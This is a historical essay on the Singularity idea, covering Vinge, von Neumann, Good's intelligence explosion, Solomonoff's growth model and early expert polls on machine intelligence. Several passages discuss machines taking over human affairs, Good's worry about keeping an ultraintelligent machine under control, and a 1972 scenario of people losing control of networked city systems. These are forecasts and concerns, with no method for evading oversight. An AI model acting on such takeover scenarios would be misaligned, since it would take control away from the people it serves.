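# The Singularity in early transhumanism and in later theories of intelligence explosion

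## What the Singularity meant and where the idea came from

Transhumanism is a movement that favours using technology to overcome human constraints such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Transhumanists have hoped for better drugs and genes, close links between brains and computers, and uploads, which are human minds copied into computers, where they could run faster and in as many copies as the hardware allows. In the late 1980s, a group of transhumanists called Extropians formed around the philosopher Max More and his magazine *Extropy*, and later around an email list. Many Extropians came to believe that technology would soon produce greater-than-human minds, and that ordinary human history would then end. They called this event the Singularity.

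Early transhumanists took the name from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. He used it to mean the point at which technology creates greater than human intelligence and earlier models of the future stop working. His best-known statement of the idea is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium.

People who took this idea seriously have disagreed about how sudden the change would be. They have also disagreed about who or what would rule afterwards: human governments with smarter tools, many competing superhuman minds, or a single superhuman mind that makes the rules for everyone else.

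Later writers settled on two terms for how fast machine intelligence would grow. A hard takeoff is a change from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman intelligence in hours, days or months. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, so people and institutions have time to respond. Neither term specifies when the change begins, so someone can expect no human-level machine before 2100 and still expect a hard takeoff once one exists.

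### One word for three ideas

People have used "singularity" for at least three different claims, and some of the confusion in later debates comes from switching between them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist from the Extropian circle, separated them in his essay "Three Major Singularity Schools".

One view is that technological progress accelerates regularly enough that one can chart its pace and extrapolate. This acceleration does not require a superhuman mind. Someone who holds only this view expects a strange future, but thinks its timing is roughly predictable.

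The Singularity can also mean a prediction horizon, a point beyond which forecasting fails. Vinge argued that a forecaster cannot work out what a smarter mind will do. He had met the problem as a novelist, and described writers of technically careful science fiction who felt "an opaque wall across the future". The problem does not depend on accelerating progress, since a superhuman mind completed after two centuries of slow, steady work would be just as hard to predict.

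"Intelligence explosion" is the statistician I. J. Good's term for a runaway process in which machines that are good enough at designing machines design better ones, which design better ones still. The idea implies nothing about the pace of technology before the first such machine exists.

The claims share a name but don't fit together well. Believers in acceleration forecast by extending trends, though the horizon is a reason to distrust such forecasts. Believers in the runaway often make confident predictions about what lies beyond the horizon, which is supposed to be unknowable. For example, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) warned in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligent AIs, meaning minds far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for their own goals.

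Vinge used all three. He used the steady improvement in computer hardware to predict the event between 2005 and 2030, expected a runaway increase in intelligence to follow, and defined the Singularity as the point where our models fail. Later writers often dropped the distinction. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, gave "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events.

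### Von Neumann's conversation

The expectation that machines would quickly overtake people is older than these terms. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces it to Alan Turing in 1951. Turing thought that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

This use of the word "singularity" comes from John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped found game theory and the theory of computing, as recalled by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial written after von Neumann's death, Ulam (1958) discussed von Neumann's doubts about how long civilisation would go on valuing abstract science. There he recalled a conversation about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing the way people live, which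 gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

Ulam's account of the conversation is a single sentence in his own words, which gives no date and doesn't mention computers or superhuman minds. He doesn't make clear which of the speakers chose the image of a singularity.

A singularity in mathematics is a point where a function stops behaving properly, as 1/x does at x = 0. Near an essential singularity, which is a worse case, the function comes arbitrarily close to every value instead of settling on one or heading steadily for infinity. The two mathematicians would have known this, and the image suits an unpredictable future better than one in which some quantity merely grows very large. It is impossible to tell whether they meant anything so exact.

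Vinge quoted the sentence as a forerunner but distinguished his own idea from it. He thought von Neumann "is still thinking of normal progress", meaning human inventors producing things at a rising rate. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was essential. Without it, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed, a different and much less alarming future. The text supports Vinge's reading, since it describes acceleration and a horizon but no runaway increase in intelligence. Ulam does describe von Neumann's late and unfinished theory of automata, which may have allowed von Neumann to conceive of such a runaway, but Ulam doesn't connect the two.

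Ulam's account also shows that a great mind can be an unreliable forecaster. He wrote that von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about its course, were mostly "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, and he was wrong. Ulam suspected that von Neumann viewed history too rationally, possibly because of his work on game theory.

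### Good's explosion

Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, developed the idea of runaway machine improvement in stages. He gave an early version at the end of a lecture on artificial nerve networks at IBM in December 1958, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He argued that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought that whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

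Good also argued in the lecture that a mechanical brain would probably not be of much use until it came near a critical size. If so, there would be only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. Later writers would call this a hard takeoff. Good did not welcome the prospect, and he valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers partly because they would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

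Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good called the coming machines "futuristic oracles" and wanted the world to end up with only one, answerable to the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he wrote, the machines would presumably hold a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one, which he called a possible route to world government. The slogan he added for the oracles suggests he was half joking, but his worry about rival machines was serious.

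The version that everyone quotes is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes only a few lines, and one can set it out in steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
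4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step is convincing for one generation. A machine that is a far better designer than the people who designed it ought to be able to improve on their work. The fourth step requires each new machine to improve on its own design in turn, by a worthwhile amount and in a reasonable time, and the definition cannot guarantee that. Whether it happens depends on the returns to research, meaning how much further progress a given increase in research effort produces. Yudkowsky and colleagues later described two conflicting pressures. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding others, but the easiest ones get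 used up first. Good's lines include only the first pressure. He had at least raised the possibility of a ceiling on machine intelligence in his 1962 chapter, though he thought one unlikely. An editor added a note at the end of the chapter, pointing out that some problems might delay even a very good artificial mind for a very long time.

On speed, Good offered only a guess about cost. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent. On this view, the step from an ordinary mind to one beyond all human minds is short, at least in engineering cost. No measurements existed to support his guess.

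The docility condition is odd because people are to control the machine by following its advice on how to control it, so they must be able to trust it before they know how. Good did not address this problem, yet he opened his paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He estimated its value at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, but added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. Vinge complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

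In his conclusions Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. His earlier forecasts were bolder. In the IBM lecture he allowed twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, for a really useful artificial brain, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. Open Philanthropy (2016), a foundation that reviewed old forecasts of AI, read the early guesses as predicting an explosion within a few decades, not merely a human-level machine. All the dates passed without anyone building the machine, which counts heavily against Good's sense of how hard it would be to build. Because nobody had such a machine, the missed dates are no evidence about what would follow from having one.

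### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Good used "explosive" to mean only far faster than had ever occurred in any science, and many growth curves would fit that description. Two of these curves matter for the Singularity, and people regularly confuse them.

A quantity x grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its size, dx/dt = kx. Every doubling then takes the same time, as with money at compound interest. In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, the rate is proportional to the square of the size, dx/dt = kx². The percentage growth rate then rises with x, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the table, both quantities start at 1 and take ten years to double for the first time.

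| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 18.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 19.98 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 4 | no value |
| 30 | 8 | no value |

The hyperbolic doublings take 10 years, then 5, 2½, 1¼ and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into 20 years. (Yudkowsky based an argument on a similar shrinking series in the 1990s.) The formula behind the column is x = 20/(20 − t), which divides by zero at year 20. An exponential curve stays finite at every date. It looks nearly vertical at the right-hand edge of any chart, but the steep part moves later when the chart covers a longer period. Vinge's phrase "an exponential runaway" therefore describes a curve that has no singularity.

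The two are hard to tell apart from data in the first ten years. At year 5, the quantity growing toward infinity is still the smaller one.

Shrinking doubling times are not enough to produce a date at which a quantity becomes infinite. Suppose the first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5, the third 3⅓, and the nth 10/n. The doubling times keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit, so the quantity eventually outgrows any exponential and is still finite in every year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a recent paper published by the research organisation Forethought, relies on this point. Its key quantity is the generation time, the time for one trip round the loop in which better machines produce better machines. Singular growth requires that time to fall rapidly towards zero.

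In theory, a real process could get onto the hyperbolic curve quite easily. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviewed models ranging from conceptual sketches to detailed economics and found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. One of the simplest models of this kind is Solomonoff's.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, described seven milestones in artificial intelligence, labeled A to G. Milestone A was the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting that began the field. Milestone B was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought was the worst bottleneck. He estimated that it was 1 to 50 years away, with 2 to 25 much more likely. Machines that could usefully work on their own improvement (C) and read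 almost any English text (D) might follow in five or ten years, and a machine near human ability in its own fields (E) a few years later. Milestone F was a machine with the capacity of the whole computer science community, and G was one with many times that capacity.

His equations cover the stretch from F to G. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. R is the yearly spending on AI computers, in units such that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the entire human community in a year at starting prices. Then

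dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first equation turns money into artificial researchers. The second makes computing get cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff took the price of computing to halve every four years with the human community alone, which sets A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173; with twice the researchers it would halve every two years. Combining the equations removes x:

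dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates, so growth is hyperbolic and c goes to infinity at a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff put that time at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so a budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long. Solving the equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.

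To estimate dates, he needed hardware prices. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, his allowance for the whole field, would cost 100 billion. Forty years of repeated halving would reduce that to about 100 million. Spending ten million a year from then on gives R = 0.1, and what he called the "infinity point" would follow about eleven years later, around 2036 on the hardware figures alone.

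Growth is spread very unevenly over the eleven years. In the exact solution for this case, c takes more than five years to double, then reaches ten about fourteen months before the end and a hundred about six weeks before the end. If the equations held that far, anyone living through this period would see a soft takeoff for most of a decade and then a hard one.

Solomonoff did not expect growth to actually become infinite. He wrote that infinities of this kind usually show that the equations break down before reaching them. He instead expected growth by a factor of at least 100 within the eleven years, which was enough for Milestone G. He was least confident that the cost of computing would keep falling. Past declines had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only faith, based on past performance, that more would be discovered.

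His second equation also assumes that the next halving of the price is never harder to find than the last. If each halving instead took twice as much research as the one before, the square would disappear, c would grow exponentially, and there would be no infinity point. The finite date therefore depends on returns to research that Solomonoff assumed and did not measure. His first equation also favors fast growth, because it turns money into working researchers with no delay for building factories or running experiments. In an afterthought to the paper, he noted two possible errors with opposite effects. He might have set the cost of a brain's worth of hardware too low by a factor of 3 to 10, and the size of machine needed to match the community too high by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine would communicate far better than separate scientists do.

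He was less worried than Good about who would be in charge. He expected people to go on making the decisions, while machines explained each new technology and predicted the results of social action. He thought people would be foolish to use anything the machines could not make understandable. But the pace of change troubled him. A scientific community a hundred times as large might produce relativity, aircraft, nuclear weapons, computers and the rest of a century's work in a single year, and people had not managed nuclear energy well even with decades to think about it.

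## What surveys of the future asked and left out, 1964 to 1990

Good and Solomonoff wrote for specialists. If many other people had also expected an intelligence explosion, signs of it should appear in the period's surveys of the future. Some were polls in which experts estimated when future inventions would arrive. Others were books that summarized futurist thought for general readers.

Polls are easier to check because the pollsters printed their questions, and they show that the idea of machines taking over received some attention. In a 1964 poll, experts themselves proposed machine supremacy as something to forecast, and a 1972 poll asked about machines taking over human affairs. But neither poll's published questions mentioned the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Good described, or suggested that the change might take only days or months.

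### The RAND study

RAND, a Californian research institute that did much of its work for the US military, ran the best-known poll. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) questioned six panels of experts about scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons over the next fifty years. They contacted about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered at least one questionnaire, 42 were RAND staff or consultants.

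Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which keeps the experts apart so that none can sway the others by eloquence or reputation. RAND researchers had been trying out different versions of it since 1948 (Daye 2018). The science panel first listed inventions that its members thought urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items and asked each member how likely each item was to arrive in successive periods. From this they worked out the year by which that member gave the item an even chance of having arrived. They then reported the general opinion back to the panel, invited anyone who disagreed to explain why, and circulated some of the explanations before asking again. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, and a typical round brought in fourteen or fifteen replies per panel.

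Predicted dates could change by decades between rounds. The median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983. Gordon and Helmer could not tell what had caused the shift, because they had reworded the question between rounds and some panel members had left while others joined.

In the second round of RAND's survey, the automation panel was asked to estimate the date of "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and the science panel was given a nearly identical item. Both lists came from the respondents' own suggestions, so some of them already had the idea. The science panel's consensus was that it would not happen for decades, if ever, and at least a quarter of the automation panel's answers were "never".

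Gordon and Helmer then changed the automation panel's question to ask when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150, which fewer than one person in a thousand does. The median answer was 1995. The last round included a note that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, and the median moved to 1990.

Gordon and Helmer gave this as an example of how clearer wording can bring a panel closer to agreement. But the new wording also changed the subject, from which kind of mind will matter most on Earth to how one machine scores on an exam. A machine could score 150 and still do only routine office work. After the change, the automation panel no longer had a question about machine supremacy, and neither panel's final list contains one.

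These are the final forecasts that bear most closely on intelligence:

| Development | Panel | Median | Middle half of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic decision-making in management and national planning | Automation | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | Automation | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | Automation | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
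| The same link | Science | 2020 | 1990–never |
| Education by recording information directly on the brain | Science | 2600 | 1997–never |

The automation panel agreed unusually closely on when the IQ machine would arrive. Across the study, the middle half of the answers typically spanned about as many years as there were from 1964 to the median date. The median for the IQ machine was 1990, which would typically mean a span of about 26 years, but the middle half spanned only 16. But the forecast was the opinion of roughly fifteen people, and it did not come true.

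The respondents and their pollsters expected little to follow from such a machine. Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' forecasts into sketches of the future, and the one for 2000 includes "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The sketch for 2100 is set more than a century after the first of these machines, but its signs of progress in automation are household robots, newspapers printed at home by facsimile and fully automated highways. Solomonoff expected machines of roughly human ability to speed up science enormously, whereas in the RAND sketches they have no visible effect on it.

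Gordon and Helmer also searched the other panels' forecasts for military uses. Their table includes oral contraceptives, which a country might put in an enemy's water supply, and specially bred intelligent animals, but not the machine with an IQ above 150. The closest they came to a feedback effect was their suggestion that recording information directly on people's brains might give a country an advantage in scientific and technological innovation.

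They still expected rapid change. They wrote of the "ever more explosive rapidity" with which new technology took hold, and thought automation might reshape industrial societies beyond recognition. In Yudkowsky's later terms, they believed in acceleration. But the item lists contain no machine that improves its own design and no period of days or months in which everything changes.

The panels expected machines to take on a good deal of responsibility, with people still in charge. They forecast that automatic decision-making would reach national planning by 1979. An early list for the automation panel also included computer systems that would make most legal decisions, but the final list had only automated searches for legal information. Gordon and Helmer worried mainly about jobs. They thought that only the ablest people would be needed to manage the automated economy and that most others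 might become "economically useless". About a third of the automation panel expected social upheavals. One idea that surprised Gordon and Helmer was the use of computers as "colleagues" instead of servants or slaves.

The panel on preventing war also raised world government as a possible goal for a stronger United Nations. Some respondents feared that a single world government might be subverted from its original purpose. Good had suggested two years earlier that linked machines might be a route to world government, but none of the measures that Gordon and Helmer list from this panel gives intelligent machines a role in it.

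RAND returned to the study in Bauman's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020). The short article credits the panels with predicting artificial organs and automated translators, counts gravity control as a miss, and doesn't mention the high-IQ machine.

### Michie's poll

Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, published a poll with a more direct question. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), an article in *Nature*, reported the 1972 responses of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence.

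One question was how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at adult human level. Michie printed the answers only as a graph. In *Michie Survey*, AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, reads the graph as a rough three-way split between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty. Counted from 1972, the first two answers correspond to 1992 and 2022.

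These are cautious dates for a field with a reputation for wild promises. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of the predictions had still not been proved wrong 43 years later. The date given in the fifty-year answers has since passed, and whether those answers were wrong depends on what counts as adult human level. Grace knew of no other survey on human-level AI from before the 2000s. The RAND question about IQ tests, asked eight years before Michie's poll, is only a partial exception because passing a written test is a much narrower achievement.

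Another question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible", most of the rest chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie didn't say how many of the 67 answered this question. Seven years after Good's paper, and before Vinge had made his case, a large minority of the specialists who replied thought machines might end up in control.

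These answers don't show that respondents expected a Singularity, because none of the questions that Michie reported was about machines improving their own design or how long they would take to go beyond the adult human level. The word "ultimate" leaves the date open, a takeover could come through a sudden seizure of power or generations of slow dependence, and "intelligent machines" could mean one ruling mind or thousands of separate systems. Most respondents thought success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

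Michie's article includes a more detailed picture of how people might lose control, from a small working party that met in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, under the auspices of the Rockefeller Foundation. Its members imagined computer networks that would run a city's telephones, electricity, traffic, police and banks. Ordinary engineering would join these systems, which would gradually gain planning abilities from AI research. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. The group suggested auditing procedures for computer programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people how the systems worked. The scenario involves no superhuman mind and no moment of crisis, so it is at most a very soft takeoff.

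A stronger version of the idea was in print by then. *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay from the period, quotes Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". Minsky left open whether people could keep some control over them, "assuming that we would want to". The essay also notes how few studies of the social impact of computers had dealt with the matter. General readers had met at least the question of whether machines would surpass people. In October 1964, the month after the RAND study, *Fortune* published Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?*

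### The books

It is much harder to show that something is missing from a book, because a single page in four hundred can be a counterexample. Two of the most famous books about the future from these years are *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970). Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had left RAND to found the Hudson Institute. *Future Shock*, a bestseller, argued that people suffer when too much change reaches them too quickly. Its theme is acceleration, one of the three ideas later called the Singularity. Neither book has been checked for what it forecast about intelligent machines, or for whether it included a runaway or machine rule, so neither can serve as evidence that these ideas were absent.

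The transhumanist books of 1989 and 1990 are only a little clearer. Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-born writer and teacher who became a central figure in the Californian futurist scene, took the name FM-2030. *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022), an encyclopedia entry by an anthropologist, describes his *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) as a manifesto for a world of limitless energy, food and joy. That description does not mention a struggle with machines or a sudden end to the human era, but one sentence cannot show what a whole book leaves out. The book's treatment of machine intelligence has also not been checked.

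The science writer Ed Regis described the same world in *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990). The journalist Wendy Grossman reviewed the book for *New Scientist* in 1992. Many years later, in the net.wars review *More Everything Forever*, she recalled its people who froze the dead, built rockets in the desert, spun chickens in centrifuges and tried to work out how to make backup copies of brains. Regis called it all "fin-de-siècle hubris". A brain backup is close to an upload, which is one possible route to superhuman intelligence. Grossman's list doesn't mention runaway growth in machine intelligence or a machine that rules people. This is weak evidence that Regis left them out, because she was recalling the liveliest parts of his book while reviewing a different one.

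Robert Ettinger, however, clearly described a sudden break in a new 1989 preface to his transhumanist book *Man into Superman* (1972). Ettinger was the physics teacher who launched the cryonics movement with his proposal to freeze the dead for later revival. Farman reports that he announced "a discontinuity in history", with mortality and humanity on one side and immortality and transhumanity on the other. Vinge was using similar language about machines, but for Ettinger the two eras are divided by victory over death.

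### Why the runaway was missing

The way polls work partly explains this. A pollster breaks the future into separate inventions and asks for a date for each. Firschein (1973) did the same in a Delphi study of AI experts, which asked when a series of hypothetical products would reach the prototype stage and then the market. This is a reasonable way to find out when people expect an automatic translator, but a poor way to find out whether they think its successors will speed up everything else on the list, because nobody has to compare the answers.

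In the RAND study, Gordon and Helmer sent every respondent the questionnaires for all six panels, so a member of the science panel could have seen that the automation panel was being asked when a machine would score above 150 on IQ tests. But the science panel was not asked how such machines would affect its predicted dates for fusion power or the control of ageing. One more question would have tested for the feedback that Solomonoff later expressed in equations.

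Gordon and Helmer warned the science panel in their first question that studies based on current technology almost unavoidably leave out discontinuous advances, and they hoped that asking about the world's needs would bring some of them to light. They conceded in their report that such a study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs". They also admitted that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions. If one member in fifteen had expected an intelligence explosion, the medians would not have shown it. Michie reported how many people chose each answer, which is the only reason anyone knows that a few of his respondents considered the risk of takeover overwhelming.

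The Delphi format explains why the polls did not link one invention to another better than it explains why nobody seems to have named the link as a development in its own right. The first round was open to almost any suggestion, so a respondent could have proposed "machines that design better machines" as an item. Respondents did propose telepathy, anti-gravity and long comas as a form of time travel. Someone may also have proposed a runaway among the minority of suggestions that Gordon and Helmer did not circulate.

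Novelty cannot explain why Michie's questions left the idea out, since by 1972 the specialists had had years to read Good. It may explain the omission from the RAND study, which came out in 1964, a year before Good's best-known account. But Good had lectured on the idea at IBM in 1958, and Gordon and Helmer listed an essay by von Neumann on surviving technology in their bibliography, so they knew of at least one person who was thinking along these lines.

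The transhumanist books need a different explanation, probably that their writers cared more about other things. According to Farman, the movement first gathered around cryonics, which drew in biologists, science fiction readers and computer scientists. Many later Extropians had belonged to a space group called L-5. For someone who hoped to escape death or leave the planet, an intelligent machine was mainly a helper or a place to keep one's mind. In 1965 Ettinger had named robots, alongside dolphins and extraterrestrials, among the non-human intelligences that people might have to learn to live with, and in 1972 he wrote about storing personalities in electronic data banks. He was interested in intelligent machines but did not make them central. Other writers already did. Hans Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) predicted that machines would match people,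 perhaps within a decade, and that a much faster process would replace biological evolution.

AI's poor reputation probably mattered as well, though only after the first poll. The RAND panels had expected automatic translators in the 1970s. By 1973, Michie was calling language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects", and he described his field's first twenty-five years as a time of "fitful growth". Researchers in that position had reason to avoid talk of machines that would outgrow humanity. The ten men at the Serbelloni meeting had come to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence, but they concluded that it was too early to speculate about the effects of their research on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023), a history of the meeting, calls that claim disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding.

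However, low expectations cannot explain the RAND result, because the 1964 automation panel was far too optimistic about machine intelligence. Its members expected a machine more intelligent than almost everyone they knew to be ready in 26 years. They went on to forecast automated highways, but not a runaway increase in machine intelligence.

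## Vinge's case for a sudden transition, 1983 to 1993

As a novelist, Vernor Vinge had to fit future inventions into one world and invent characters to live in it. He found that he couldn't invent the characters beyond a certain level of technology, because the technology would have made them more intelligent than he was. He turned this difficulty into a forecast, briefly in a 1983 magazine column and at length in a 1993 paper.

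### The story nobody could write

In 1962, during his last year of high school, Vinge planned a story about the first man to have a direct link between his mind and a computer. In an account that Barnes & Noble excerpts from *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he says his younger sister found the plot dull except for the chimpanzee, the first subject of the experiments. So Vinge wrote about the chimpanzee and put off "the important story" about a human. "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in *Analog* magazine in 1966. Its hero, Norman, can call up secret documents from a vast memory, but when he picks the wrong one, he gets a flood of facts that he struggles to shut off.

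Vinge later tried to sell a version of the story about a human instead of a chimpanzee. According to *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), an essay about his fiction, the editor John W. Campbell sent it back with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can write a chimpanzee raised to roughly human intelligence because he knows what that intelligence is like. But he can only assert that a character is far cleverer than any person, since he has to think of every plan the character makes.

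Vinge was still thinking about this when he collected his stories in *True Names... and Other Dangers* (1987). Leggiere's short review, also titled *True Names...And Other Dangers* (1998), quotes Vinge as saying that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". He thought the best that writers could do was creep up to the edge.

### The *Omni* column and *Marooned in Realtime*

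The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes Vinge's recollection that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that if anyone ever built a mind equal to a human one, things would very soon be very different. New ideas would no longer come from people, so people could not know what those ideas would be. He made this argument in a 900-word column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

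In the column, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, meaning that nobody could see into it. When the journalist Kevin Kelly later described a singularity to him as the point where a mathematical function goes infinite, Vinge replied that he used the word because things beyond that point are unknowable. His version did not require any quantity to become infinite.

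In the column, Vinge also gave writers the rule of thumb that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

Vinge more or less followed his own rule in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the sequel to *The Peace War*, an adventure set after a holocaust. The Singularity comes in the twenty-third century, but the characters miss it because they are inside "bobbles", fields in which time stops. They come out at various dates after 2250 to find the cities in ruins and everyone gone. In a line quoted on Goodreads' *Marooned in Realtime Quotes*, the speaker thinks it absurd to call this the Extinction, because it was "a Singularity, a place where extrapolation breaks down". Two astronauts suspect that humanity became superintelligent and left for somewhere better suited to its interests, but Vinge never confirms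 it. Because his characters miss the transition, he could write about it without writing any superhuman characters.

MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* credits the two novels with the idea of a spike of change so intense that humanity would be unrecognisable afterwards. But the change in the book takes years. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* describes one group of slightly superhuman people who learn to distil antimatter from the sun and build a time machine, and a slightly cleverer group, two years later, who find both projects boring.

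The change does not come from AI either. Hal Finney, a programmer in the Extropian circle, noted in 1998 that in the novel something like telepathy had been joining everyone on Earth into a group mind. Yudkowsky (1998) agreed in his reply, *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, and Vinge told 3:AM in *time will tell* that the book was about amplifying human intelligence.

### The argument of 1993

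Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993, sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The abstract predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. Vinge began with four ways in which this might happen:

- Someone builds computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
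- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

He saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one would be enough. But he acknowledged that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would delay all three.

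Vinge also based his dates on hardware progress, which he wrote had followed an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, citing Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The deadline in a forecast of "within thirty years" moves each time the forecast is repeated, so Vinge named the years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, by any route. He gave no probability. In Kelly's 1995 interview he was less specific, saying that if his ideas were right, it would happen within fifty years, or by 2045.

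Here Vinge argues from evidence about hardware to a conclusion about minds. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This makes his dates less certain, but it also makes a sudden change more plausible, which he didn't spell out. If the software first works on hardware more powerful than it needs, the first machine of human ability could immediately run faster than a person.

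Vinge offered almost no argument for the step from human-level to superhuman machines, whereas Good had at least guessed at the cost. If people could build the first, Vinge wrote, there was "little doubt" that they could build the second soon after. He was just as brief with Kelly (1995) in *Singular Visionary*, where he called the step "only a small leap to imagine".

Vinge used what he called his best analogy to explain why smarter minds would speed everything up. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because a new design can be tested only by real animals living or dying with it. People can try things out in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that could run such mental simulations at much higher speeds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond the lower animals.

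The analogy makes a large acceleration believable, because one has happened before. But a simulation can replace an experiment only when the simulator already knows the relevant rules. An engineer can test a bridge on paper because others have measured the strength of steel, but someone working on a new material must still run experiments. A faster mind would spend more of its time waiting for the results. Vinge's comparison omits this delay, as Solomonoff's equations had.

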